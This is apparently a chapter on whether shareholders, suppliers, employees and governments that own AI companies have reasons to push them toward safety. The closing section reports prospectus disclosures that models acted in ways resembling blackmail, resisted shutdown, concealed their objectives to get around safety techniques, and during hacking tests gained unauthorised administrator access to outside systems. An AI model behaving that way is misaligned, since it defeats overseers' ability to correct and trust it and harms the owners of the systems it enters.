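The saver with $130 of SpaceX also owns small stakes in banks, retailers, hospitals and drug companies. If an AI company caused a banking crisis or a long power cut, those other holdings would lose value. A universal owner is an investor so diversified that its return depends more on the whole economy than on any one company. Such an investor bears part of the external costs that one of its companies imposes on the others, so it has a financial reason to want those costs reduced.

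Condon (2021) argues in *Externalities and the Common Owner* that a diversified owner should want a company to stop a harmful activity if the owner's share of the cost of stopping is smaller than its share of the losses avoided elsewhere in the portfolio. Corporate law usually assumes instead that shareholders all want each company to be worth as much as possible.

Suppose a saver has 3% of her portfolio in a frontier AI company and 97% in other companies. The company can take a course that would raise its own value by 20% and lower the value of the rest by 1%. For her portfolio, the result is

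0.03 × 20% − 0.97 × 1% = 0.60% − 0.97% = **−0.37%**.

On a $500,000 portfolio, she gains $3,000 on the AI company and loses $4,850 on everything else, a net loss of $1,850. Somebody who owned only the AI company would be 20% richer. More generally, if w is the share of the portfolio in the company, g the company's gain and l the loss on the rest, an investor loses money whenever w·g is less than (1 − w)·l. With a gain of 20% and a loss of 1%, the investor breaks even when w is about 4.8%, so anyone with less than that in the company should oppose the plan.

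Condon worked through a similar example in which BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager, forces the oil companies Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%. If each company's shares fell by 20% as a result, BlackRock's stakes in them would lose $6.3 billion. In a standard economic model of climate change, the damage avoided across the rest of its portfolio would be worth $9.7 billion, for a net gain of $3.4 billion. The estimate of avoided damage adds up a century of modelled damage and depends on the discount rate, and Condon calls the comparison an oversimplification.

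Some diversified investors behaved as the theory predicts. By 2019, according to Condon, 360 institutions managing $34 trillion had joined Climate Action 100+, a campaign to press companies for emissions targets. In 2018, sponsors withdrew 12 of 20 shareholder proposals on climate scenarios because the boards had already agreed to them. Concentrated shareholders in the same companies gave less support to climate proposals, as one would expect if the benefit went to diversified investors' other holdings. But fund managers had other reasons to join, such as attracting clients who cared about the climate, and their commitment proved weak under political pressure. In February 2024, State Street and JPMorgan's asset-management arm left the campaign, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international business.

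In *Systematic Stewardship* (2022), the law professor Jeffrey Gordon turned the argument into advice for index-fund managers. Stewardship is how a manager uses the votes and access that come with its clients' shares. A diversified portfolio already protects clients from trouble at any one company, because gains at other companies tend to offset it. Gordon argued that managers should therefore focus on risks to the whole market, such as climate change and financial instability. A frontier AI company that could damage the whole economy would pose this kind of risk.

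### Objections to the argument

*The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) examines the universal-owner argument for climate change and concludes that people should expect very little from it. All three limits it identifies also apply to AI.

Index funds have little influence over most companies, because most are private or have a controlling shareholder. *Controlling Externalities* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2023) supports this with its finding that index funds concentrate their environmental engagement in countries where ownership is dispersed. Among the American frontier AI companies, index funds have much influence only at Microsoft. Zuckerberg and Musk have far more than 4.8% of their wealth in the companies they control, so in the portfolio example they would want the 20% gain.

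Fund managers also have clients with conflicting interests. A manager that runs a broad market fund often also runs a technology fund. If the technology fund has 30% of its money in the AI company, and its other holdings also lose 1%, the plan that costs the broad fund 0.37% earns the technology fund 5.3%. Managers usually vote all their funds' shares the same way, so one group of clients loses whichever way they vote. Condon acknowledges this problem but points out that many pension funds avoid it because they pay everyone from a single pool. These funds may therefore make better universal owners than the index-fund managers who hold more of the stock.

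The remaining limit Tallarita identifies is that index funds bear only a fraction of the social cost, because they share in losses at the companies they own but not in losses that fall on others. Suppose a release earns an AI company $20 billion and does $100 billion of damage, of which $10 billion falls on other listed companies and $90 billion on workers, small businesses and people in countries where few own shares. An investor who owns the same percentage of every listed company comes out ahead, because the companies together gain $10 billion, even though society loses $80 billion.

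The gap is widest for a disaster that kills people. In the previous section's example, a riskier plan raised the company's value by 20% and added 0.1% to a shareholder's risk of death. A universal owner with $500,000, of which 3% is in the company, gains $3,000. If the disaster would also wipe out her portfolio, her expected financial loss is 0.1% of $500,000, or $500. A fund manager who considered only her money would support the plan, but at the US government's figure for the value of a life, the owner would pay about $13,000 to avoid the added risk. Her portfolio can't lose more than 100% of its value, so even a manager who perfectly protects her financial interests will undercount the danger of extinction. Managers practicing Gordon's version of stewardship would undercount it too, because they aim at clients' financial returns.

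A loss to the rest of the portfolio also doesn't always harm society. If a company releases a model that does the work of expensive business software at a tenth of the price, software companies' shares fall while their customers benefit. A universal owner might want to delay such a release, and the delay would be bad for almost everyone else.

### When a portfolio gains from a race

Many index investors differ from the owner discussed so far, who has only a small part of the portfolio in the AI company and whose other holdings lose from its actions. The Nasdaq-100's weighting rules allow the companies with weights above 4.5% to make up almost 48% of the index together, so a fund that tracks it can have much of its money in a few technology companies. Some of the fund's other holdings can also gain when AI developers compete harder, because the developers buy more chips, data centres and electricity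 from them.

Suppose 40% of a portfolio is in AI developers and their suppliers, and a faster race would raise their value by 5%. That adds 2% to the portfolio. If the other 60% falls by 1%, the portfolio loses 0.6%, for a net gain of 1.4%. If banks and retailers become more productive by using the new models, the other 60% may not fall at all.

Whether investors who own the whole market benefit from slowing AI down depends on how much of the market profits from faster development and how much harm they expect it to cause. People disagree enormously about the likely harm. Investors who welcome the race to develop AI could be wrong to do so, because share prices might not reflect its dangers until it is too late.

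### Directors' duties to one company

Even shareholders who agreed that a company was harming their portfolios might be unable to make its directors respond. James McRitchie, a diversified investor who owned Meta shares, sued Zuckerberg and Meta's other directors, arguing that they had breached their duties by pursuing Meta's profits at the expense of the wider economy, on which most of its shareholders' wealth depended. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company, not as owners of other investments.

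Under the business judgment rule, the ruling still lets directors consider diversified investors' wishes, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024). The court also outlined ways for a company to bind itself to serve those investors. A board could probably cite its index-fund holders to justify caution, but it could also ignore them.

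Tallarita's *Fiduciary Deadlock* argues that the problem extends beyond directors. It uses a hypothetical emissions cut at ExxonMobil to describe conflicts among the duties that fund managers owe to clients, executives to shareholders, and controlling shareholders to minority ones. A fund manager who gets a company to sacrifice its own value for the rest of the market may be asking its directors to breach their duty. Condon answers, in part, that investors can usually give a reason that concerns the company itself, such as lawsuits or future regulation, and that courts are unlikely to ask whether it is the real one. This works for moderate requests, since a serious AI accident would hurt the developer too. A request to give up a fifth of the company's value would be much harder to defend.

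Directors at Anthropic and OpenAI already have to balance outsiders' interests, so they can consider harm to other companies. But the law does not let index funds enforce that duty on behalf of the rest of the market.

### Why fund managers spend little on stewardship

An individual saver has good reason not to study the companies in her fund, as explained in the discussion of rational apathy. A large manager votes for millions of savers at once, but it also has a weak incentive to study the companies, because it pays for good stewardship while its clients keep nearly all the benefit.

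*Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019), by the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst, argues that index fund managers have little incentive to spend money on stewardship because they keep so little of the gain. Suppose a manager's funds hold 5% of a company, and its stewardship makes the company worth $1 billion more. Its clients gain $50 million. If the manager charges them 0.03% a year, it earns an extra $15,000 a year. It would lose money if the stewardship cost $1 million, even though its clients would gain fifty times that amount. The stewardship also wouldn't attract customers from a competing index fund, because the competitor holds the same shares and gains just as much.

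The same calculation applies to Condon's oil example. The portfolio would gain $3.4 billion, but at a fee of 0.03% BlackRock would receive about $1 million a year in added fees, and to get it BlackRock would have to wage a bitter public fight with two of the world's largest companies.

Bebchuk and Hirst found that the three largest index-fund managers employed few people to do this work. BlackRock had 45 stewardship staff, Vanguard 21 and State Street 12, and each manager held shares in more than 11,000 companies. That is about 250 companies per person at BlackRock and more than 900 at State Street. Bebchuk and Hirst assumed that an employee costs $300,000 a year, so the extra $15,000 in the example would pay for about two and a half weeks of one person's time. BlackRock later enlarged its team to around 70, which still leaves more than 150 companies per person.

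They also argued that fund managers have reasons to side with executives. Companies choose who runs their employees' retirement plans, and fund managers value that business. A fund manager that used its influence forcefully might also provoke politicians into restricting it.

*The New Titans of Wall Street* (2019), by Jill Fisch, Assaf Hamdani and Steven Davidoff Solomon, argues that index funds do benefit from improving the companies they can't sell, because they also compete with funds that pick stocks and lose clients if the market as a whole does badly. Staff numbers can also mislead, because one policy on AI can apply to hundreds of companies and managers can give most of their attention to the largest. Alphabet and Microsoft are among the largest holdings of any American market fund, so they would get more than an average share of that attention.

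Managers also have a stronger incentive to prevent harm to the whole market. If a manager with $10 trillion in shares and a 0.03% annual fee prevented a 1% fall, it would save its clients $100 billion and keep $30 million a year in fees. A 1% chance of preventing the fall would be worth about $300,000 a year to the manager, enough to pay one specialist. This supports Gordon's view of where managers should direct their effort. But the manager would pay for the work while its clients received more than 99.9% of the benefit, and it also earns an extra $30 million a year for every 1% that an AI boom adds to the market.

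### Common ownership and competition

A fund manager might affect the AI race without doing any stewardship. Vanguard and BlackRock are among the largest shareholders of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which all compete in AI. Economists call this common ownership, and some think it weakens competition.

Suppose one AI company spends $10 billion to release a model earlier and takes $12 billion of profit from its rivals. Its shareholders gain a net $2 billion. An investor who owns the same percentage of every company in the industry gains nothing when profit moves from one company to another, but still bears a share of the $10 billion cost. If managers ran each company for such investors, they would spend less on trying to overtake each other.

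The best-known evidence concerns airlines. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), the economists José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu compared ticket prices on American routes with how much the ownership of the airlines flying them overlapped. They estimated that common ownership raised fares by 3% to 7%. To test whether common ownership caused the higher fares, they looked at BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival fund manager, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons that had little to do with fares. Fares rose more on the routes where the deal increased common ownership most.

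Other economists dispute the evidence that common ownership raises prices, even in the industries studied most. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the airline data in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). The measure of common ownership combines shareholdings with the airlines' market shares, and they found that the correlation with prices came from the market shares, which can be linked to prices for many other reasons. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson (2021) studied breakfast cereals and found that prices were more consistent with companies maximising only their own profits than with companies also considering their rivals' profits.

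It is also unclear how index funds would cause the effect. They could do so by failing to push for tougher competition, without ever asking executives to raise prices. Condon cites several studies in which executives' pay depended less on beating rivals when the companies had more owners in common. Condon also notes that large investors are inconsistent, denying that they can influence competition between companies while advertising their power to make companies cut emissions.

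Common ownership seems unlikely to slow the AI race much. Index funds could not make the founder-controlled companies compete less. OpenAI isn't listed, and an American company that slowed down might lose ground to Chinese developers that its shareholders don't own. The funds also own chipmakers and other suppliers. If $6 billion of the $10 billion in the example became profit for those suppliers, the race would cost the common owners $4 billion instead of $10 billion.

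Common ownership could even speed up research. *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (Ángel López and Xavier Vives, 2019) showed that common owners may want companies to do more research when rivals can benefit from the results. AI developers learn a great deal from each other through published papers and staff who change jobs. Safety research spreads the same way, so an owner of several AI companies has more reason than an owner of one to want them to share methods for preventing accidents.

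Any fund manager that tried to slow the whole industry would face antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit output. Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal companies, and climate campaigns such as Climate Action 100+, to reduce coal production and raise prices. The managers denied it, but in August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. Under universal-owner theory, the alleged conduct would count as investors reducing an external cost. A manager that asked Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft to jointly hold back their next models could expect a similar suit, but asking each company separately for better safety testing would carry less legal risk.

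## Suppliers, employees and governments as shareholders

Strategic investors, employees and governments that hold shares in a company can want something other than a higher share price, and most have ways to get it without voting. An index fund, by contrast, profits from Anthropic only through dividends or a higher share price. A strategic investor is a shareholder that also supplies, buys from or competes with the company. Google, which owns 13.4% of Anthropic, sells it computing power, uses its Claude models and competes with them. Employees have wages and careers at stake as well as shares, and a government that held shares would also be regulating the company.

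### How suppliers' money comes back

Seven chip and computing companies bought $26.0 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares in a private sale alongside the IPO, at the IPO price of $83 a share, according to Anthropic (2026). Google and Nvidia invested $10 billion each, AMD invested $2.5 billion, and Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC invested the rest. Anthropic has promised to spend far more than that with some of them. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports the stakes below from the final prospectus, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments to Amazon and Google.

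| Supplier | Stake after the IPO, at $83 a share | What Anthropic has agreed to pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 14.6%, worth $161 billion, plus notes that can convert into $128 billion of shares | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 |
| Google | 13.4%, worth $147 billion | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Microsoft | $1 billion bought at the IPO, plus earlier shares | At least $47.2 billion by June 2033 |
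| Broadcom | Less than 0.1%, worth $1 billion | About $125.2 billion in rent over five years |

*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Google's contract at about $16.5 billion a year. At that rate, Google will receive the $10 billion it paid for its new shares in a little over seven months. It has to spend most of this revenue on running data centres. But if it keeps a fifth of that $10 billion as profit, and would have lost the business without investing, the shares will have cost it a net $8 billion. Anthropic doesn't rely only on suppliers for the money to pay Google, since its customers paid it $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

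Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and has also agreed to lend it up to $42 billion of the rent. When Anthropic borrows, Broadcom accepts a note instead of cash. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the 9% annual interest is added to the debt every quarter, and that the rate is 13% on notes issued while Anthropic is in breach. At 9%, $1 billion of rent deferred for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion.

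Microsoft has a similar arrangement with OpenAI on a larger scale. It had invested $13.75 billion by October 2024, according to press reports cited in the US Federal Trade Commission staff study *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). In its October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud (AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026)), about eighteen times that investment.

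In September 2025, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had estimated Nvidia's sales at roughly $35 billion per gigawatt, so each $10 billion invested would have accompanied about $35 billion of sales. The companies never completed that deal, and Nvidia instead invested $30 billion in OpenAI's funding round in early 2026. Nvidia now owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic and profits when either company uses its chips.

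The FTC's staff called this pattern circular spending and noted that it may reduce what a cloud company could lose on its investment. It also gives the supplier a reason to favour spending that other shareholders should oppose. If Anthropic bought $10 billion more computing from Google than it could use well, and Anthropic's value fell by $4 billion as a result, Google would lose $0.5 billion on its shares but earn $2 billion on the sale at a 20% profit margin.

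### Influence without votes

The suppliers' stock, called Class N, generally becomes ordinary voting stock when a supplier sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Suppliers give up votes while they hold the shares, so their influence comes mainly from contracts. Because the buyer generally gets voting stock, the suppliers' lack of votes should not lower the sale price.

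Some of the suppliers' financing depends on how fast Anthropic grows. Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, and $10 billion of that remained after its purchase at the IPO. Google can defer part of this money if Anthropic misses revenue targets (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity. AMD committed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and deployed its chips, but it bought half of that early, at the IPO.

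If Anthropic held back a model because of a safety problem, it could miss a revenue target and have to wait for Google's money. This matters less now than before the IPO. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the public and private share sales, compared with $70.7 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after September.

Those commitments probably influence Anthropic more than the conditional financing does. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimums whether or not it uses the computing, and using less than it expected doesn't let it cancel. If the $70.7 billion falls due evenly, Anthropic must pay nearly $18 billion every three months. It could delay a new model for three months and keep selling the old ones, but the bills would stay the same, which creates pressure to release even if no supplier asks it to.

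A supplier can have this kind of power without owning shares. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX, which owns its competitor xAI, at a price due to reach about $3.1 billion a month. From early 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Musk could then force Anthropic to replace a large part of its computing within three months, although SpaceX would lose one of its largest sources of revenue.

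The FTC's study is the best source on what such contracts contain, because the agency could compel the companies to hand over private documents. It covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using documents submitted up to September 2024. The staff found that:

- at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions;
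- some contracts gave the cloud company exclusive or preferential treatment, or required the developer to treat it as well as other cloud companies;
- cloud companies could see confidential financial and technical information, including the performance of models, and could use some of it to build competing products;
- contract terms and technical barriers could make it harder for developers to change suppliers.

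Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. When Microsoft gave up the seat, OpenAI said it would meet regularly with its partners, partly to improve cooperation on safety and security. One person also sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, warned in the agency's press release that such partnerships could lock developers in and expose sensitive information. But FTC staff pointed out that the rights varied between partnerships, as did how much the companies had used them. Much of the contract detail is blacked out, and the partners have since renegotiated many of the terms. Zinner similarly writes that Anthropic's newer contracts show what suppliers are allowed to do, but not that any supplier has pressured the company.

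Better evidence of Microsoft's influence comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but within three days it offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. That made the employees' threat to leave much more credible, because they had somewhere to go with enough computing power to continue their work.

### Whether suppliers want caution

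Suppliers that hold shares in a customer could lose a great deal if that customer caused a disaster. Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic will spend with it. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on those holdings (Fortune, 2026). Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude through their clouds. Limited liability protects them only as shareholders, so someone harmed by a model could try to sue them as sellers, and they have far more money than Anthropic to pay damages.

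Compared with an ordinary saver, Amazon has the knowledge to notice a danger and enough money at stake to act on it. But a large stake also makes a gamble more attractive. In the imaginary release described earlier, a company worth $1 trillion had a 99% chance of gaining $50 billion and a 1% chance of losing everything. Amazon would own 23.6% of Anthropic if it converted all its notes. If it owned that share of the imaginary company and had a 20% profit margin on a $110 billion contract, it would expect to gain about $9 billion from the release.

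Broadcom is more like the lenders in Jensen and Meckling's analysis, who bear much of the loss from a gamble and share little of the gain. If it also earned 20% on its rent, the 1% chance of losing that income would cost it an expected $250 million, while its $1 billion of shares would gain only about $40 million on average. It should therefore oppose the release, although a little over $1 billion in extra orders would be enough to change that. A supplier that expects its customer to keep growing therefore has much less reason to be cautious than one that only wants to collect on its existing contract.

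Suppliers can also profit when their customers are careful. Broadcom collects the same rent whether Anthropic uses the equipment to train a new model or to test an old one for dangerous behaviour. But a long delay hurts a supplier if it leaves the customer unable to pay or unwilling to order more.

Google has another interest because Gemini competes with Claude. If Anthropic delayed a model and $10 billion of its value moved to Google, Google would lose $1.3 billion on its Anthropic shares and gain $10 billion. Google might therefore welcome caution at Anthropic, but the public would be no safer if Google released a similar model in the meantime.

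The little evidence on how partners handle safety is not encouraging. OpenAI and Microsoft, an investor with billions of dollars at stake, had set up a joint board to review powerful models before release. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft denied this at first and later confirmed it. The test seems to have done no serious harm.

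### Employees' shares

AI companies pay much of their employees' compensation in shares or rights to shares. These usually vest over about four years, so employees earn them gradually and lose the unvested part if they leave. OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal.

Employees of a private company usually can't sell their shares until the company holds a tender offer, in which it arranges for investors to buy shares at a set price. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of stock in a tender offer that valued the company at $500 billion. When a company goes public, a lock-up agreement typically stops employees and early investors from selling for up to 180 days, so that they don't sell large numbers of shares at once. The shares that suppliers bought alongside Anthropic's IPO have no lock-up,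 but securities law will generally prevent suppliers from selling them on the public market for at least six months.

The break-even formula for shareholders who could die in a disaster gives a troublingly high risk threshold for employees. An employee with $1.5 million of stock gains $300,000 if the company's value rises by 20%. If she would pay for safety at the government's rate of $13 million per death avoided, that gain outweighs any added risk to her life below about 2.3%. The threshold for someone who buys ten Anthropic shares is about one in 80,000.

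Employees' incentives also depend on when they can sell their shares. An employee in a lock-up loses money if an accident happens before the lock-up ends. Once she has sold, she keeps the money whatever the company does. If she expects to sell next spring, a danger that won't become apparent for three years barely affects her finances, but a delayed product launch could cost her a lot. After she sells and puts the money into an index fund, she has little more financial reason to favour risk than other savers, and she can criticise the company without hurting her wealth.

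Employees' knowledge and bargaining power weigh against these incentives. Unlike outside shareholders, they see a model's test results before its release, hear the arguments over whether to delay it, and can tell whether the company follows its own rules. They are also hard to replace, and competitors will hire them quickly. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees, many of whom presumably owned Google stock, signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, but in 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build AI weapons.

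Employees can also use their power in ways that serve their financial interests. When OpenAI employees helped bring Altman back in 2023, a tender offer valuing the company at about $86 billion was at risk. Loyalty to Altman and distrust of the board could explain their revolt just as well, so the episode doesn't prove that they acted for money. But employees would usually become richer if their company sped up, which weakens the case for relying on them to slow it down.

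### OpenAI's exit agreements

For years, OpenAI also used equity to discourage former employees from speaking out. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity. Documents that Piper published a few days later showed that the company could also exclude former employees from tender offers, which would leave them with shares they couldn't sell.

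Kokotajlo refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2024. The New York Times put his vested equity at about $1.7 million, and he said it was around 85% of his family's wealth. Few people would accept that loss to keep the right to criticise a former employer. The threat of losing equity would have worked best on those who had the most, who were often the longest-serving employees and the most likely to know something worth reporting.

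Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual, and removed the clause from its standard exit papers. It later said former employees could take part in tender offers on the same terms as current ones.

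In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using financial penalties to prevent criticism about risk and to let employees report concerns anonymously. A California law in force since January 2026 protects employees who assess catastrophic risks at frontier developers when they report a serious danger to the authorities, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel.

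These changes removed the most direct threat, but a former employee who exposes a serious problem may still reduce the value of her own shares. Companies can also use equity in milder ways. For example, Rijo reports that Anthropic employees lose a special class of voting stock if they join a competitor, though that stock has no cash value.

### Public stakes in AI companies

OpenAI has proposed making the American public a shareholder. In July 2026, it was in early talks about giving the US government 5% of the company, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI wanted other leading AI companies to contribute similar stakes to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The plan would probably need congressional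 approval, and it was unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would take part.

OpenAI was valued at $852 billion at the time, so the 5% stake would have been worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 per American. Alaska's fund holds more than $80 billion for fewer than 750,000 people, or over $100,000 each. If Anthropic and SpaceX also contributed 5%, at values of $1.58 trillion and $2 trillion, the American fund would hold only about $650 per person. A 5% stake would pay a meaningful dividend only if the companies became many times more valuable.

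If AI replaces a large share of human work, income could move from wages to whoever owns the AI companies, and more than a third of American adults own no stock. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman proposed that large companies pay an annual tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares to a fund, which would distribute the proceeds to every adult. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, suggested that AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if those profits became extraordinarily large. Unlike a grant of shares, this promise would cost a company nothing unless its profits reached that level.

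A public stake barely changes how much risk citizens should accept. Someone with $125 of OpenAI in a national fund gains $25 if the company's value rises by 20%, which is trivial compared with even a small added risk of death. The stake might still affect citizens' political attitudes, as small holdings did in the experiment with Israeli voters, but probably only if they followed the fund closely.

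Foreign governments own stakes in these companies through investment funds. MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In a 2025 memo that Wired obtained, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that Gulf investors could gain soft power if the company came to count on them for future funding rounds. Suppliers have the same kind of influence, and giving investors shares without voting rights does not prevent it.

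### When the regulator owns shares

A government that owns part of an AI company loses money when its rules reduce the company's value. If a safety rule cut OpenAI's $852 billion value by 10%, a government fund with a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion, or $12.50 per American. That loss should not matter much to a government that takes the danger seriously, because the expected harm that the company couldn't pay for in the imaginary release was $190 billion. But voters would see a smaller dividend at once and never see the disaster that the rule prevented.

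The government already has a financial interest in these companies' success through the 21% federal tax on corporate profits. A 5% claim on after-tax profits would raise its share of each dollar of profit only from 21 cents to about 25. However, a new rule immediately affects the value of a developer's shares, even when the developer is making losses and pays little or no income tax. Holding shares in particular companies could also tempt officials to favour those companies over competitors that hadn't contributed shares.

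*When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), by the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro, gives some reason to worry that governments may be lenient with companies they partly own. It compared public and private organisations' compliance with American laws on clean air and safe drinking water. The public ones broke the rules more often and were less likely to pay a penalty when they did. However, governments ran those organisations outright, and regulators may find it harder to punish a public water utility than a company in which a government fund holds 5%.

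The US government has also begun to acquire financial interests in chip companies that it regulates. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in return for export licences. The government restricts such exports on national security grounds, so it would earn money by allowing sales that it had previously blocked as too dangerous. In the same month, it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, but agreed not to take a board seat and, with some exceptions, to vote as Intel's board recommended. Those terms limit political interference in the company, but the government still has a financial interest in Intel's share price.

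Norway separates the roles of shareholder and regulator better, because its sovereign wealth fund invests only abroad and so doesn't own the companies that Norwegian ministries regulate. An American fund built from shares in American AI companies couldn't copy this, but it could gradually sell the donated shares and buy a broad index. The public would then gain less if AI companies did far better than other companies, but the government would also have less to lose by restraining them.

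The conflict is more than theoretical, because OpenAI was discussing a gift of shares with the Trump administration while that administration was deciding how soon the company could sell its products. A month before the proposal, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners because of national security concerns, and OpenAI had delayed the wider release. According to The American Bazaar, one aim of the proposal was to strengthen the company's ties with the administration.

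## What ordinary investors can learn from company disclosures

In this section, an ordinary investor understands a company if she can say what she owns, how the company could make or lose money, and how it could affect the world. Disclosure helps most with the first. For example, in June 2026, analysts at the data company PitchBook (2026) could not tell whether Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president, would control the company through a special class of shares. Anthropic disclosed the answer on the cover of its prospectus four months later.

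### What the law requires

SEC rules require a prospectus to include audited accounts, a description of the business, important lawsuits, executives' pay, the company's dealings with insiders and the main risks of buying the shares. Managers must also discuss known trends that are likely to affect results. The company must add any information needed to keep the rest from misleading investors, but it has no general duty to tell them everything they would like to know.

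Many of these duties cover only material information. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court called a fact material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. Courts apply the same test to decisions to buy or sell. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court held that judges should assess events that may never happen by weighing their probability against their size relative to the company's whole business.

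The hypothetical release described earlier had a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of harm and bankrupting a company worth $1 trillion. Shareholders' expected loss is $10 billion, which is probably material. Their expected loss would be the same if the harm were $2 trillion or $200 trillion, so the company has no reason under the materiality test to tell buyers how large the harm could be.

Some harm never becomes material to investors. If criminals used a chatbot to steal $500 million a year from pensioners, and neither courts nor customers held the developer responsible, the thefts would barely affect the value of a $1 trillion company. They would become material if they were likely to bring lawsuits, new regulation or a boycott that cost the company a lot of money.

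Congress has occasionally required disclosure to benefit people other than investors. In 2010 it ordered listed companies to report whether minerals in their products might have financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. California already requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. A shareholder who wants to know what a model could do to other people will usually learn more from these policies and summaries than from the prospectus.

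SEC staff review a prospectus for missing or unclear information but do not decide whether the company is a good investment or whether its product is safe. Anthropic had to state on the cover that the SEC had neither approved the shares nor passed judgment on the document's accuracy.

### What Anthropic told buyers

Risk warnings fill 93 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's October prospectus (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They contain 69,800 words, about four and a half times as many as in Meta's IPO filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Reading them at a typical 240 words a minute takes nearly five hours. At $20 an hour, that time is worth almost $100, or 12% of the $830 price of ten shares. SEC rules require a summary of up to two pages when the warnings exceed 15 pages, and most small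 buyers would do better to start there.

Anthropic's warning that attracted most attention was that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic also said that some models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic warned that this could make it harder to measure alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

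The prospectus also reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Disclosures like this are more useful than warnings about what "could" happen because they show how safeguards failed in practice.

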